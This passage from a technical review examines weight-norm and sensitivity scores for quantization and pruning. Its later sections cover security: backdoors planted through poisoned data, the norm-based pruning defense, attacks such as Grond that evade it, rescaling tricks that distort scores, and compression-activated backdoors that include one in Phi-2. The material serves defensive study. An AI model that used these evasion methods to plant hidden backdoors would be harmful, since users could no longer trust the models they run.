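Like the skewness score for pruning, kurtosis and the Z-score measure the shape of the weight distribution and ignore its scale. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a weight's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few weights are far larger than the rest. The Z-score also responds to these large weights, because they inflate the standard deviation, so fewer weights lie more than one standard deviation from the mean. The best single score was kurtosis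 on the Llama models and the Z-score on the Qwen models.

The combined score did best on all four. It adds a measure based on singular values to kurtosis, and for matrices that write into the skip connections, it gives more weight to directions that strongly affect the scores of the output tokens. This weighting stands in for part of the downstream Jacobian and requires no data. However, much of the advantage may come from how the score merges these measures. Replacing the merging step lowered accuracy by up to 4.08 percentage points on Qwen2.5-14B, while the best and worst complete scores differed by only 2.79 points on that model.

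These results show how good each score's split into two halves was, but they don't include a rank correlation. Zhang and colleagues also didn't compare the scores with a random split or fixed schedule, so it is unclear how much the weaker scores improved on an uninformed choice.

Data-free scores can still work about as well as scores that use sample text. In a comparison with four scores that use sample text, the combined score gave the highest average accuracy on three models and came within 0.49 points of the best on the fourth. One of those four, which measures how much a layer changes the direction of its input, ranked first on Llama-3.1-8B and last on Qwen2.5-7B. A data-free score is the obvious choice when the relevant text is private or nobody knows what the model will be used for.

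Saving computation is a weaker argument for using weight norms. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of rounding every layer of LLaMA-3-8B to three different bit widths, on three kinds of text, in about 43 minutes on one data-center GPU. Direct measurement is therefore practical for a model of that size if suitable text exists.

### Scores that compare the network's outputs

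The broadest comparison covers 13 scores on image classifiers. *RAMP* (Población-Criado, Garcia-Gasulla and Quinones, 2026) tested ResNet-18, EfficientNet-B0, ConvNeXt-Tiny and TinyViT on a dataset of synthetic images. The researchers rounded the weights and activations of one layer at a time to 8 bits and recorded the drop in accuracy. For each score, they then measured the share of the most sensitive 10% of layers that were also in the score's top 10%, and did the same for 20% and 30%. A random ranking would average about 0.2 across the three cutoffs.

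| Score | Calculated from | Average share found |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler or Jensen–Shannon divergence | Outputs before and after rounding | 0.766 |
| Cosine dissimilarity | Outputs before and after rounding | 0.726 |
| Hessian trace (HAWQ-V2) | Derivatives of the loss | 0.509 |
| Standard deviation of the weights | Weights | 0.496 |
| Variation in range between channels | Weights | 0.465 |
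| Estimated signal-to-rounding-noise ratio | Weights | 0.269 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Weights | 0.045 |
| Number of parameters | Layer size | 0.031 |

The two divergences measure how far rounding shifts the predicted probabilities. Población-Criado and colleagues acknowledge that these measures have a built-in advantage because they use the same outputs that determine accuracy. They also require running the network for each rounded layer, which takes nearly as much work as measuring accuracy directly. However, they need no labels and can detect changes too small to alter any answer.

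The standard deviation is the score in this test closest to a norm, because it roughly equals the root mean square weight if the weights average about zero. It identified far more of the sensitive layers than chance would, and nearly as many as the Hessian trace, which requires data and derivatives. But it was inconsistent, identifying 67% of the most sensitive tenth of layers in TinyViT and only 14% in ConvNeXt-Tiny.

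The last two scores did much worse than chance, which suggests that they are informative but rank the layers in reverse. A high signal-to-noise ratio means little noise, so ranking layers from the highest ratio down would put the least disturbed layers first. Población-Criado and colleagues take the low figure as confirmation that damage to the weights poorly predicts damage to task performance, but reversing the ranking would have been a fairer test.

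They also used three of the scores to decide which layers to leave unrounded, and ran the four networks on two processors. Accuracy fell by more than 15 percentage points on two networks with the Hessian trace, on one with the standard deviation and on none with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Each of these drops occurred on both processors. On EfficientNet-B0, using the standard deviation preserved accuracy but saved little time. Each image took 8.6 milliseconds on an Apple M1, compared with 9.1 before rounding and 7.0 with the divergence, probably because most of the time-consuming layers were left unrounded.

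Kong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *A KL Lens on Quantization*, ran a similar test on four Mamba language models and two hybrids, Hymba and Zamba, which combine Mamba-style layers with attention. They rounded one layer at a time to 8 bits and ranked the layers by how much perplexity rose. The table gives Kendall's coefficients for Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and for the signal-to-noise ratio, here calculated from the model's outputs.

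| Model | KL divergence | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Mamba-380M | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Mamba2-130M | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Hymba | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Zamba | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.71 |

KL divergence did better on average, but the signal-to-noise ratio did better on both hybrids, the study's main subject. The text gives the ratio's average as 0.76, which is correct only if Mamba2-130M is excluded. It also reports a paired test with a p-value below one in a million, but the same kind of test on these six pairs of coefficients gives about 0.1.

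A more serious problem is that the reported coefficients are hard to reconcile. KL divergence has two directions, depending on which model's probabilities serve as the reference, and the two are nearly equal for small changes. Yet the other direction had an average coefficient of −0.13. The change in cross-entropy had an average coefficient of −0.06, although perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy and the two must rank layers identically on the same text. Some of these figures must come from different definitions or different text, so the 0.79 needs replication.

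The KL ranking was still useful. Rounding all of Mamba-130M to 4 bits raised perplexity from 21.59 to about 3 × 10³⁵. Using the ranking to keep the most sensitive layers at higher precision held perplexity to 21.61, but increased the file size from 84 to 136 megabytes. The top of the ranking matters most for choosing these layers. When Kong and colleagues rounded the parts of Hymba separately to 4 bits, a single block caused over 70% of the total rise in perplexity.

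Lee and colleagues' score requires only one backward pass through the model and the statistics of each layer's inputs. It multiplies the average squared length of a layer's input by the average squared length of the loss gradient at the layer's output, much like the formula for random noise. The query, key and value matrices in an attention block receive the same input, so a score based on inputs alone is the same for all three.

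In LLaMA-2-7B, this score selected the down projections of the feed-forward layers as the first matrices to raise from 2 bits to 3, which lowered perplexity from 8.19 to 7.21. The input-only score selected the gate projections, which are the same size, and raising those lowered perplexity only to 7.40. The score assumes that rounding noise is equal everywhere, so it omits differences in that noise, which are the only thing the largest weight can predict.

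### Perplexity and reasoning give different rankings

All these tests use a single measure of damage as the ground truth. Wang and colleagues compared three measures by rounding one layer at a time to 3 bits in LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The measures were perplexity on Wikipedia text, the loss on math word problems and the loss on science questions.

Kendall's coefficient between the perplexity and math rankings was −0.08 for LLaMA and 0.02 for Qwen. The rankings for the two reasoning tasks also agreed poorly, with coefficients of 0.20 for LLaMA and 0.08 for Qwen. The highest coefficient was 0.38, between the perplexity and science rankings for Qwen. Of LLaMA's eight most sensitive layers by perplexity, two were also among the top eight for math, the number expected by chance.

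Despite their other differences, all three rankings put the last layer first by a wide margin, so an engineer who can protect only one layer would choose the same one under any of the three measures. Rounding the last layer raised LLaMA's perplexity by 131%, while rounding any other layer raised it by no more than 5.2%.

The differences among the remaining layers may be partly noise. Rounding a single layer lowered the math loss for 10 of LLaMA's 32 layers and 11 of Qwen's 28. It lowered LLaMA's science loss for 24 of 32, so the "top eight" for science are just the eight layers where rounding raised the loss. Wang and colleagues used 64 samples per measure, which would make small effects hard to rank. They suggest that rounding may lower the loss by acting as a kind of regularization. The gradient term could also explain the decreases, in which case the math ranking would depend on the rounding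 scheme as well as on the layers.

Even so, the result counts against the idea that a network has a single correct sensitivity ranking. A norm score produces only one ranking, so if tasks really rank layers differently, it can be right for at most one of them. Wang and colleagues' method combines the perplexity and math results in a weighted sum, with math given a 70% share. As that share ranged from 50% to 90%, average accuracy after rounding varied by only half a point, but accuracy on math problems varied between 43.8% and 46.2%.

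### Why heavy rounding changes the ranking

Most scores that use derivatives compute them at the original weights. Hu and colleagues tested how well such derivatives predict the effect of rounding Llama 3.2 1B to 4 bits. The loss rose by 0.100, but the gradient term predicted a rise of 0.0009, and the second-order term had a magnitude of 0.00006. They conclude that rounding moves the weights out of the region where a Taylor expansion around the original weights is valid.

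Their own figures suggest a different explanation. They also moved the weights only part of the way to their rounded values. If the second-order term accounts for everything beyond the gradient term, that remainder should be proportional to the square of the distance moved, so the last column below should be constant.

| Fraction of the way | Rise in loss | Gradient term | Remainder | Remainder / fraction² |
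|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000181 | 0.0000089 | 0.0000092 | 0.092 |
| 0.05 | 0.000273 | 0.000045 | 0.000228 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 0.00100 | 0.00009 | 0.00091 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.099 |

It is nearly constant. A second-order expansion with the right coefficient would have predicted a rise of about 0.092, or 92% of the true figure. The expansion works at 4 bits, but the estimate of the Hessian was too small by a factor of about 1,500. Hu and colleagues built that estimate from squared gradients, a common shortcut. If they averaged the gradients over all the tokens in a text before squaring them, much of the signal would have cancelled, which could explain why the estimate was so small.

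The estimated second-order term also ranks the 16 layers poorly. Its size has a Spearman correlation of only about 0.24 with the rise in loss from rounding each layer alone. These separate rises add up to 0.093, so interactions between layers account for only about 7% of the total rise at 4 bits, although Hu and colleagues cite the gap as evidence that layers depend on one another.

Their remedy, the post-quantization integral, averages the gradient along the straight line from the original weights to the rounded ones. Multiplying this average by the weight changes gives the exact change in loss. Approximating the average with 32 points along the line gave 0.1026, against a true value of 0.1024. The method requires the rounded weights, so it can be used to explain the damage only after rounding. To score individual weights, Hu and colleagues use absolute values so that positive and negative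 contributions don't cancel. The early layers are the most sensitive by this score, but when they rounded layers separately, rounding the last eight raised the loss about 1.5 times as much as rounding the first eight.

The evidence for a real shift is stronger at 3 bits. *ScaleBITS* compares four scores with layer sensitivities measured in a Gemma2-9B model already rounded to 3 bits. One gradient score and two second-order scores, all calculated at full precision, did not recover the measured order. Gradients taken at the rounded weights did recover it, though they overstated the size of the changes. The paper shows this in plots and gives no correlation. The second-order scores rely on approximate Hessians, so poor estimates may again be part of the problem. The comparison also favors gradients from the rounded model, because the true changes were measured there. But an engineer deciding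 which layers of a heavily rounded model should get more bits also needs the sensitivities at the rounded weights.

A small example shows how a ranking can shift. Suppose two layers have errors a and b, and the loss rises by (a + b)². If the second layer has no error, an error of 0.1 in the first raises the loss by 0.01. The same error raises the loss by a further 0.21 if b is already 1, and lowers it by 0.19 if b is −1. The curvature is the same in all three cases, but the slope at a = 0 is zero only when b is zero. In a real network, heavy rounding also changes the curvature, because it changes the inputs of later layers, which neurons are active and how certain the predictions are.

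Two further results in *ScaleBITS* fit this account. In five random trials, giving one layer an extra bit helped less as the rest of the model became more precise. In Llama3-8B at a uniform 3 bits, the second and last layers had by far the highest estimated sensitivity, but the differences between layers shrank once the method redistributed the bits. The method therefore recalculates its gradients after every round of changes. The whole process took 16 to 36 rounds and up to an hour on one GPU for Llama3-8B. A norm score calculated from the original weights would give the same ranking in every round.

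## Norm scores in security and adversaries who shape them

The networks in the earlier experiments came from researchers with no reason to hide anything in the weights. But many people run networks that strangers trained, and a stranger who knows which score the user will compute can shape the weights to make that score misleading.

An attacker might want to hide a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The attacker might plant one in an image classifier by adding a small patch of pixels to some of the training images and relabeling those images as one chosen class. The trained network then assigns almost any image with the patch to that class, but it still classifies ordinary images correctly, so testing its accuracy on them doesn't reveal the backdoor.

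### Finding backdoor channels by their norms

A small patch has to change the output a great deal, so some channels probably respond to it unusually strongly. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, built a defense on this idea, which they call channel-Lipschitzness pruning. For each channel, they limit the ratio between a change in the channel's output and the change in the image that caused it:

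response of the channel ≤ (norm of its own weights) × (product of the spectral norms of all earlier layers).

The channels in a layer share the second factor, so comparing them requires only the first.

To compute it, they first fold batch normalization into the convolution. A channel with small weights can still respond strongly if batch normalization then multiplies its values by a large number. They arrange each channel's weights as a matrix, with one row per input channel and one column per position in the filter, and take the spectral norm. Finally, they set to zero every channel whose norm exceeds

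(mean norm in the layer) + u × (standard deviation of the norms in the layer).

If the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, u = 3 removes the channels with norms above 1.6. The procedure uses no images and took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

To check the idea, Zheng and colleagues planted a backdoor in a ResNet-18 and measured how much each channel's output changed when they added the trigger. Most of the channels that changed far more than the others also had abnormally high norms. They then pruned ResNet-18 networks with seven kinds of backdoor on both CIFAR-10 (u = 3) and Tiny ImageNet (u = 5). The table gives averages. Attack success is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the attacker's class.

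| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.03% | 93.36% | 98.72% | 2.81% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 63.43% | 62.39% | 97.47% | 1.89% |

Four rival defenses, which all used some clean images, did worse on average. The best of them left an attack success rate of 4.30% on CIFAR-10 and 17.62% on Tiny ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 comparison is doubtful because two of the rivals have identical figures, to two decimal places, for three of the seven attacks, which looks like a copying error.

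The cut-off is hard to choose. The best u for VGG-16 was about 9, which did not work for other architectures. Zheng and colleagues recommend 3 to 4 in general, but a user without any images can't check whether the pruning has damaged the network. The rule also finds only outliers. At most a tenth of any list of numbers can lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, so with u = 3 the method can't remove more than a tenth of a layer's channels.

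This score measures how strongly a channel responds to its input, not how much noise its weights tolerate. As the random-noise formula showed, the channel's own norm has no direct effect on the damage from absolute noise. Zheng and colleagues contrast their method with a rival, adversarial neuron pruning, which disturbs the channels and checks the network's output. This pruning method is closer to a test of tolerance, but it needs data.

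Removing the channels with the largest norms lowered clean accuracy by only about one percentage point, so in these networks a large norm did not mean, as is commonly assumed, that the channel was necessary for the ordinary task.

### Backdoors trained to keep the score ordinary

In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published attacks against a range of defenses, including channel-Lipschitzness pruning. On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, the pruning cut the attack success rate below 10% for nine of them. The rate was still 49% for BadNets, a simple patch attack, and at least 98% for Narcissus and Adap-blend. Zheng and colleagues had reported 1.38% for a BadNets attack, though they poisoned 10% of the training images and Xu, Liu and colleagues poisoned 5%. So the defense was less dependable than the original results suggest, even against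 attackers who had not prepared for it.

They then designed an attack, Grond, to withstand this pruning. Broadly, its training keeps any channel's norm from standing out, so the backdoor is spread over many channels instead of a few. The table shows how well the pruning worked on CIFAR-10.

| Training images poisoned | Attack success before pruning | Attack success after pruning | Clean accuracy after pruning |
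|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.04% | 87.89% | 93.29% |
| 1% | 93.51% | 87.56% | 94.33% |
| 0.5% | 92.91% | 86.82% | 94.52% |

A more accurate score of the same kind would not have made the defense work against Grond. Xu and colleagues also pruned channels by their measured response to the trigger, although a real defender would not know the trigger. For each of ten older attacks, they found a cut-off that removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. With Grond, removing the most responsive channels also reduced clean accuracy, because the backdoor and the ordinary task did not use clearly separate channels.

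Pruning can also fail when an attack doesn't try to evade it, and the score was evidently a poor guide on the InceptionNeXt architecture even without evasion. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, six of eight older attacks on InceptionNeXt still succeeded more than 60% of the time after pruning. When Xu and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 with Grond's trigger but without controlling the norms, attack success was 96.81% before pruning and 96.57% after.

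Random noise did not remove the backdoor either. At the highest noise level on the batch normalization weights and biases, Grond's clean accuracy fell from 94.16% to 84.30%, while attack success rose from 98.04% to 99.74%. A backdoor can therefore tolerate more noise than the ordinary task in the same network, just as some tasks in a language model tolerate more damage than others.

Defenders who control the training can also search the data for poisoned images. When Grond's attacker had poisoned 5% of the data, one method found 2,499 of the 2,500 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 671 of the 47,500 clean ones. At 1% poisoning, it found only 208 of 500 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 6,690 clean ones.

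### Changing scores by rescaling

Whoever supplies the weights can also change many norm scores without any training. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant, leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. Accuracy therefore stays the same, and no one can detect the change by running the network on inputs.

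Folding batch normalization into the weights before computing norms prevents only some of this manipulation. In a ReLU network, a supplier can still multiply a channel's γ and β by a positive factor and divide the channel's weights in the next layer by the same factor, which changes the folded norm but not the network's function. The supplier can therefore give the channel almost any norm.

The table shows whether rescaling can change the order in which some of the earlier scores rank things.

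| Score | What it ranks | Rescaling whole layers | Rescaling single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming norm | Neurons in a layer | Order stays | Order can change |
| Layer norm | Layers | Order can change | Order can change |
| Product of layer norms | Networks | Order stays | Order can change |
| Tail exponent | Layers | Order stays | Order can change |
| Incoming norm × outgoing norm | Neurons in a layer | Order stays | Order can change |
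| Path-magnitude | Weights | Order stays | Order stays |

Rescaling neurons doesn't change the product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing norms in a network with one hidden layer, but it can in a deeper one. Suppose neurons A and B both have an incoming norm of 1. A connects only to neuron C in the next layer, with a weight of 1, and B connects only to neuron D, with a weight of 0.5. Their products are 1 and 0.5. If someone multiplies D's incoming weights by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10, B's outgoing norm becomes 5 and its product exceeds A's, although the network still computes the same function.

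Path-magnitude resists this. The exact Optimal Brain Damage score and Datta and colleagues' product of a weight and its derivative also resist it, but both need data. Users can also put the network into a standard scaling before computing norms.

A norm score that resists rescaling can still be manipulated in other ways. A ReLU neuron with a very negative bias may never switch on, so it contributes nothing to the output, but its weights still add to the path-norm. An attacker who controls training can also change how the network computes its answers, as Grond does.

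### Backdoors that compression switches on

Some attackers exploit what users do to the weights after downloading them. Evans and Tanner studied backdoors that compression activates. On triggered images, the attacker trains the full network to answer correctly and its compressed copies to give the attacker's answer. A user who tested the full network would find no backdoor, even with the right trigger.

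Other researchers had activated such backdoors by pruning and rounding, and Evans and Tanner showed that low-rank approximation can activate them too. When they reduced the rank of the last layer of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 10 to 8, attack success rose from 10.0% to 98.4%, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 93.3%. The backdoor in the language model Phi-2 was less well hidden, since it already worked on 45.5% of triggered questions at full rank. Reducing the rank from 2,560 to 1,500 raised this to 86.0% but also lowered clean accuracy from 84.0% to 77.5%.

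The size of the discarded part gives little warning of this. When a user lowers the rank of the last layer, the margin falls by

sum over the discarded directions of (stretch factor) × (component of the layer's input in that direction) × (component of the difference between the two classes).

A direction with a stretch factor of only 0.1 can lower the margin by 2 if the other components are 20 and 1. The same direction may hardly matter for an ordinary image. Pruning-activated backdoors exploit a similar assumption, that small weights are safe to remove.

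Evans and Tanner applied their margin-Lipschitz bound to a ResNet-18 with a backdoor that pruning activates. Under this bound, pruning cannot change the predicted class if √2 × L × (norm of the removed weights) is less than the margin, where L is the Lipschitz constant. They tested one input, with a margin of 2.55 and an estimated L of about 564.

| Weights removed | Norm of the removed weights | Largest margin change the bound allows | Margin after pruning |
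|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0020 | 1.61 | 2.55 |
| 12% | 0.0135 | 10.76 | 2.55 |
| 16% | 0.0726 | 57.77 | 1.23 |
| 17% | 0.0914 | 72.87 | −2.83 |

The guarantee held at 10%. At 11% the bound already allowed a change of 5.40, more than the margin, but the class did not change until 17%. (The norm printed for 11%, 0.0168, is probably a misprint for 0.0068. It is larger than the norm for 12%, which is impossible when the smallest weights go first, and it does not give 5.40.)

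The guarantee is very conservative when measured by the size of the change. It covers changes with a norm of up to 2.55 / (√2 × 564) = 0.0032, whereas the class changed at a norm between 0.0726 and 0.0914, which is 23 to 29 times as large. It looks fairly tight when measured by the share of weights removed, 10% against 17%, because the smallest weights are so close to zero that removing the smallest tenth barely changes the network.

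It is also not a strict guarantee, because that would require an upper limit on the slope at every point between the original and the pruned weights. Evans and Tanner estimated L from the slope at particular weights, using an iterative method that approaches the steepest slope from below.

The 10% threshold doesn't carry over to other networks, either. Across repeated training runs of the same kind, attack success averaged 41% after 10% pruning, with a standard deviation of 49 points, and 96% after 20% pruning. The large spread at 10% means the backdoor was fully active in some networks and dormant in others. The paper reports five runs per experiment, but the 10% figures fit three runs better, with one at about 98% and two at about 13%.

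### Noise as a defense

Adversarial images contain small changes chosen to make a network give a wrong answer. Some researchers have tried to defend against them by adding random noise inside the network, hoping it would disrupt the attacker's calculations.

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, randomly set some neurons' outputs to zero at each layer. Neurons with larger outputs were more likely to be kept, and the method scaled up the kept outputs so that each neuron's average output stayed the same. On CIFAR-10, adding this method to a network already trained on adversarial images raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points when the attacker could change each pixel by 16 or 32 out of 255. These results hold only for the attacks of that time, and the method added noise to the neurons' outputs, not the weights.

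Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, compared four defenses for the ImageNet classifier VGG19: noise on the input image, on the weights, on both, and an ensemble of randomly perturbed copies of the network. To their surprise, noise on the image alone worked best. They drew the noise for every weight from the same distribution, regardless of which layers tolerate noise. They also tested the defenses on adversarial images made for the unprotected network, so their results are weak evidence about attackers who allow for the noise.

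More recent work uses noise to prove that some attacks must fail. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapts PixelDP, a method that adds noise inside the network and averages the predictions over many runs. If the leading class is far enough ahead in that average, no image change up to a certain size can alter the predicted class.

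A norm determines how much noise this takes. Yan and colleagues add the noise to the output of the patch embedding, the first layer of a vision transformer, which turns each small square of the image into a vector. The noise has to mask any change that an attacker could cause there, so for one common type, Laplace noise,

noise scale = (norm of the layer) × (size of the image change) / ε,

where a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. With ε at 1, a layer norm of 2 and image changes of up to 0.1, the noise scale is 0.2. In practice, they keep the noise fixed and divide the layer's weights after every training step so that the norm stays at 1. If they overestimate the norm, they shrink the signal more than necessary.

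The bound that PixelDP normally uses for Laplace noise can be much larger than the layer's correct norm, which is the largest outgoing L1 norm of any pixel value. The bound is larger because it adds up the weights for every position in a patch, although each pixel occupies only one position. In one trained network, the correct norm was 1.00 and the bound was 14.14. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the same Laplace noise but different constraints. Without noise, accuracy was 92.92%.

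| Quantity held at 1 | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|
| Usual upper bound on the L1 norm | 28.87% |
| Exact L1 norm | 70.83% |
| Spectral norm | 85.50% |

The spectral norm limits the length of a change instead of the sum of its absolute values, so the usual proof for Laplace noise no longer applies. Yan and colleagues adapted an earlier result to give a new proof. With more noise than in the table, a network trained under the spectral constraint gave answers that were correct and certified against changes of length up to 0.03 for 64.34% of test images, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

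The constraint also changes the layer's weights, because training has to find useful weights that satisfy it. In one run, the ratio of the usual bound to the spectral norm fell from 137 to 54 in the first 20 epochs and then stayed near 55. A norm that training resets to 1 after every step can't show how much noise the layer tolerates.

High accuracy under noise does not guarantee robustness either. When Yan and colleagues added the noise after the first attention block instead, accuracy on images of house numbers stayed close to the noise-free level at every noise setting. The network had adapted to the noise during training, but they had no limit on how far a change in the image could move the values at that point, so they could not certify any robustness.

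### Certifying and ranking

A certificate guarantees that no disturbance below a certain size will change the answer. This remains true however much the underlying bound overestimates the damage, but an overestimate weakens the guarantee or requires more noise. In PixelDP, using the usual bound instead of the exact norm lowered accuracy by 42 percentage points. The bounds on neuron failures and on weight changes can serve as certificates in the same way.

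Certificates can all be true and still rank layers in the wrong order. Suppose one layer tolerates changes of up to 10 and another up to 4, but bounds certify them only up to 1 and 2 respectively. Anyone who uses these certificates to decide which layer to protect will choose the first, although the second tolerates less.

The difference matters more when an attacker supplies the weights. Rescaling one neuron in the earlier two-neuron network raised the product of maximum neuron norms from 1.1 to 2 or 11 without changing the function. If each input is off by at most 0.1, the certified limit on the output error rises from 0.11 to 0.2 or 1.1, while the true limit remains 0.11. The attacker can therefore make the certified limit too loose to be useful, but it remains valid if the user computes it from the weights that will run. The attacker can also use rescaling to put the neurons in any order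 by incoming norm, so a defense that removes the neurons with the largest norms will remove whichever ones the attacker chose.

A score can rank channels usefully without being a valid bound. The spectral norm that Zheng and colleagues compute for a channel can understate how strongly the channel responds to a change in its input. For example, a filter with two input channels and two positions, whose weights form the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), has a spectral norm of 1. An image change with the same values has a length of 1.41 and changes the channel's output by 2, a ratio of 1.41. The score therefore can't be used to certify anything, but it was good enough to find the backdoor channels in most of the older attacks on ResNet-18.
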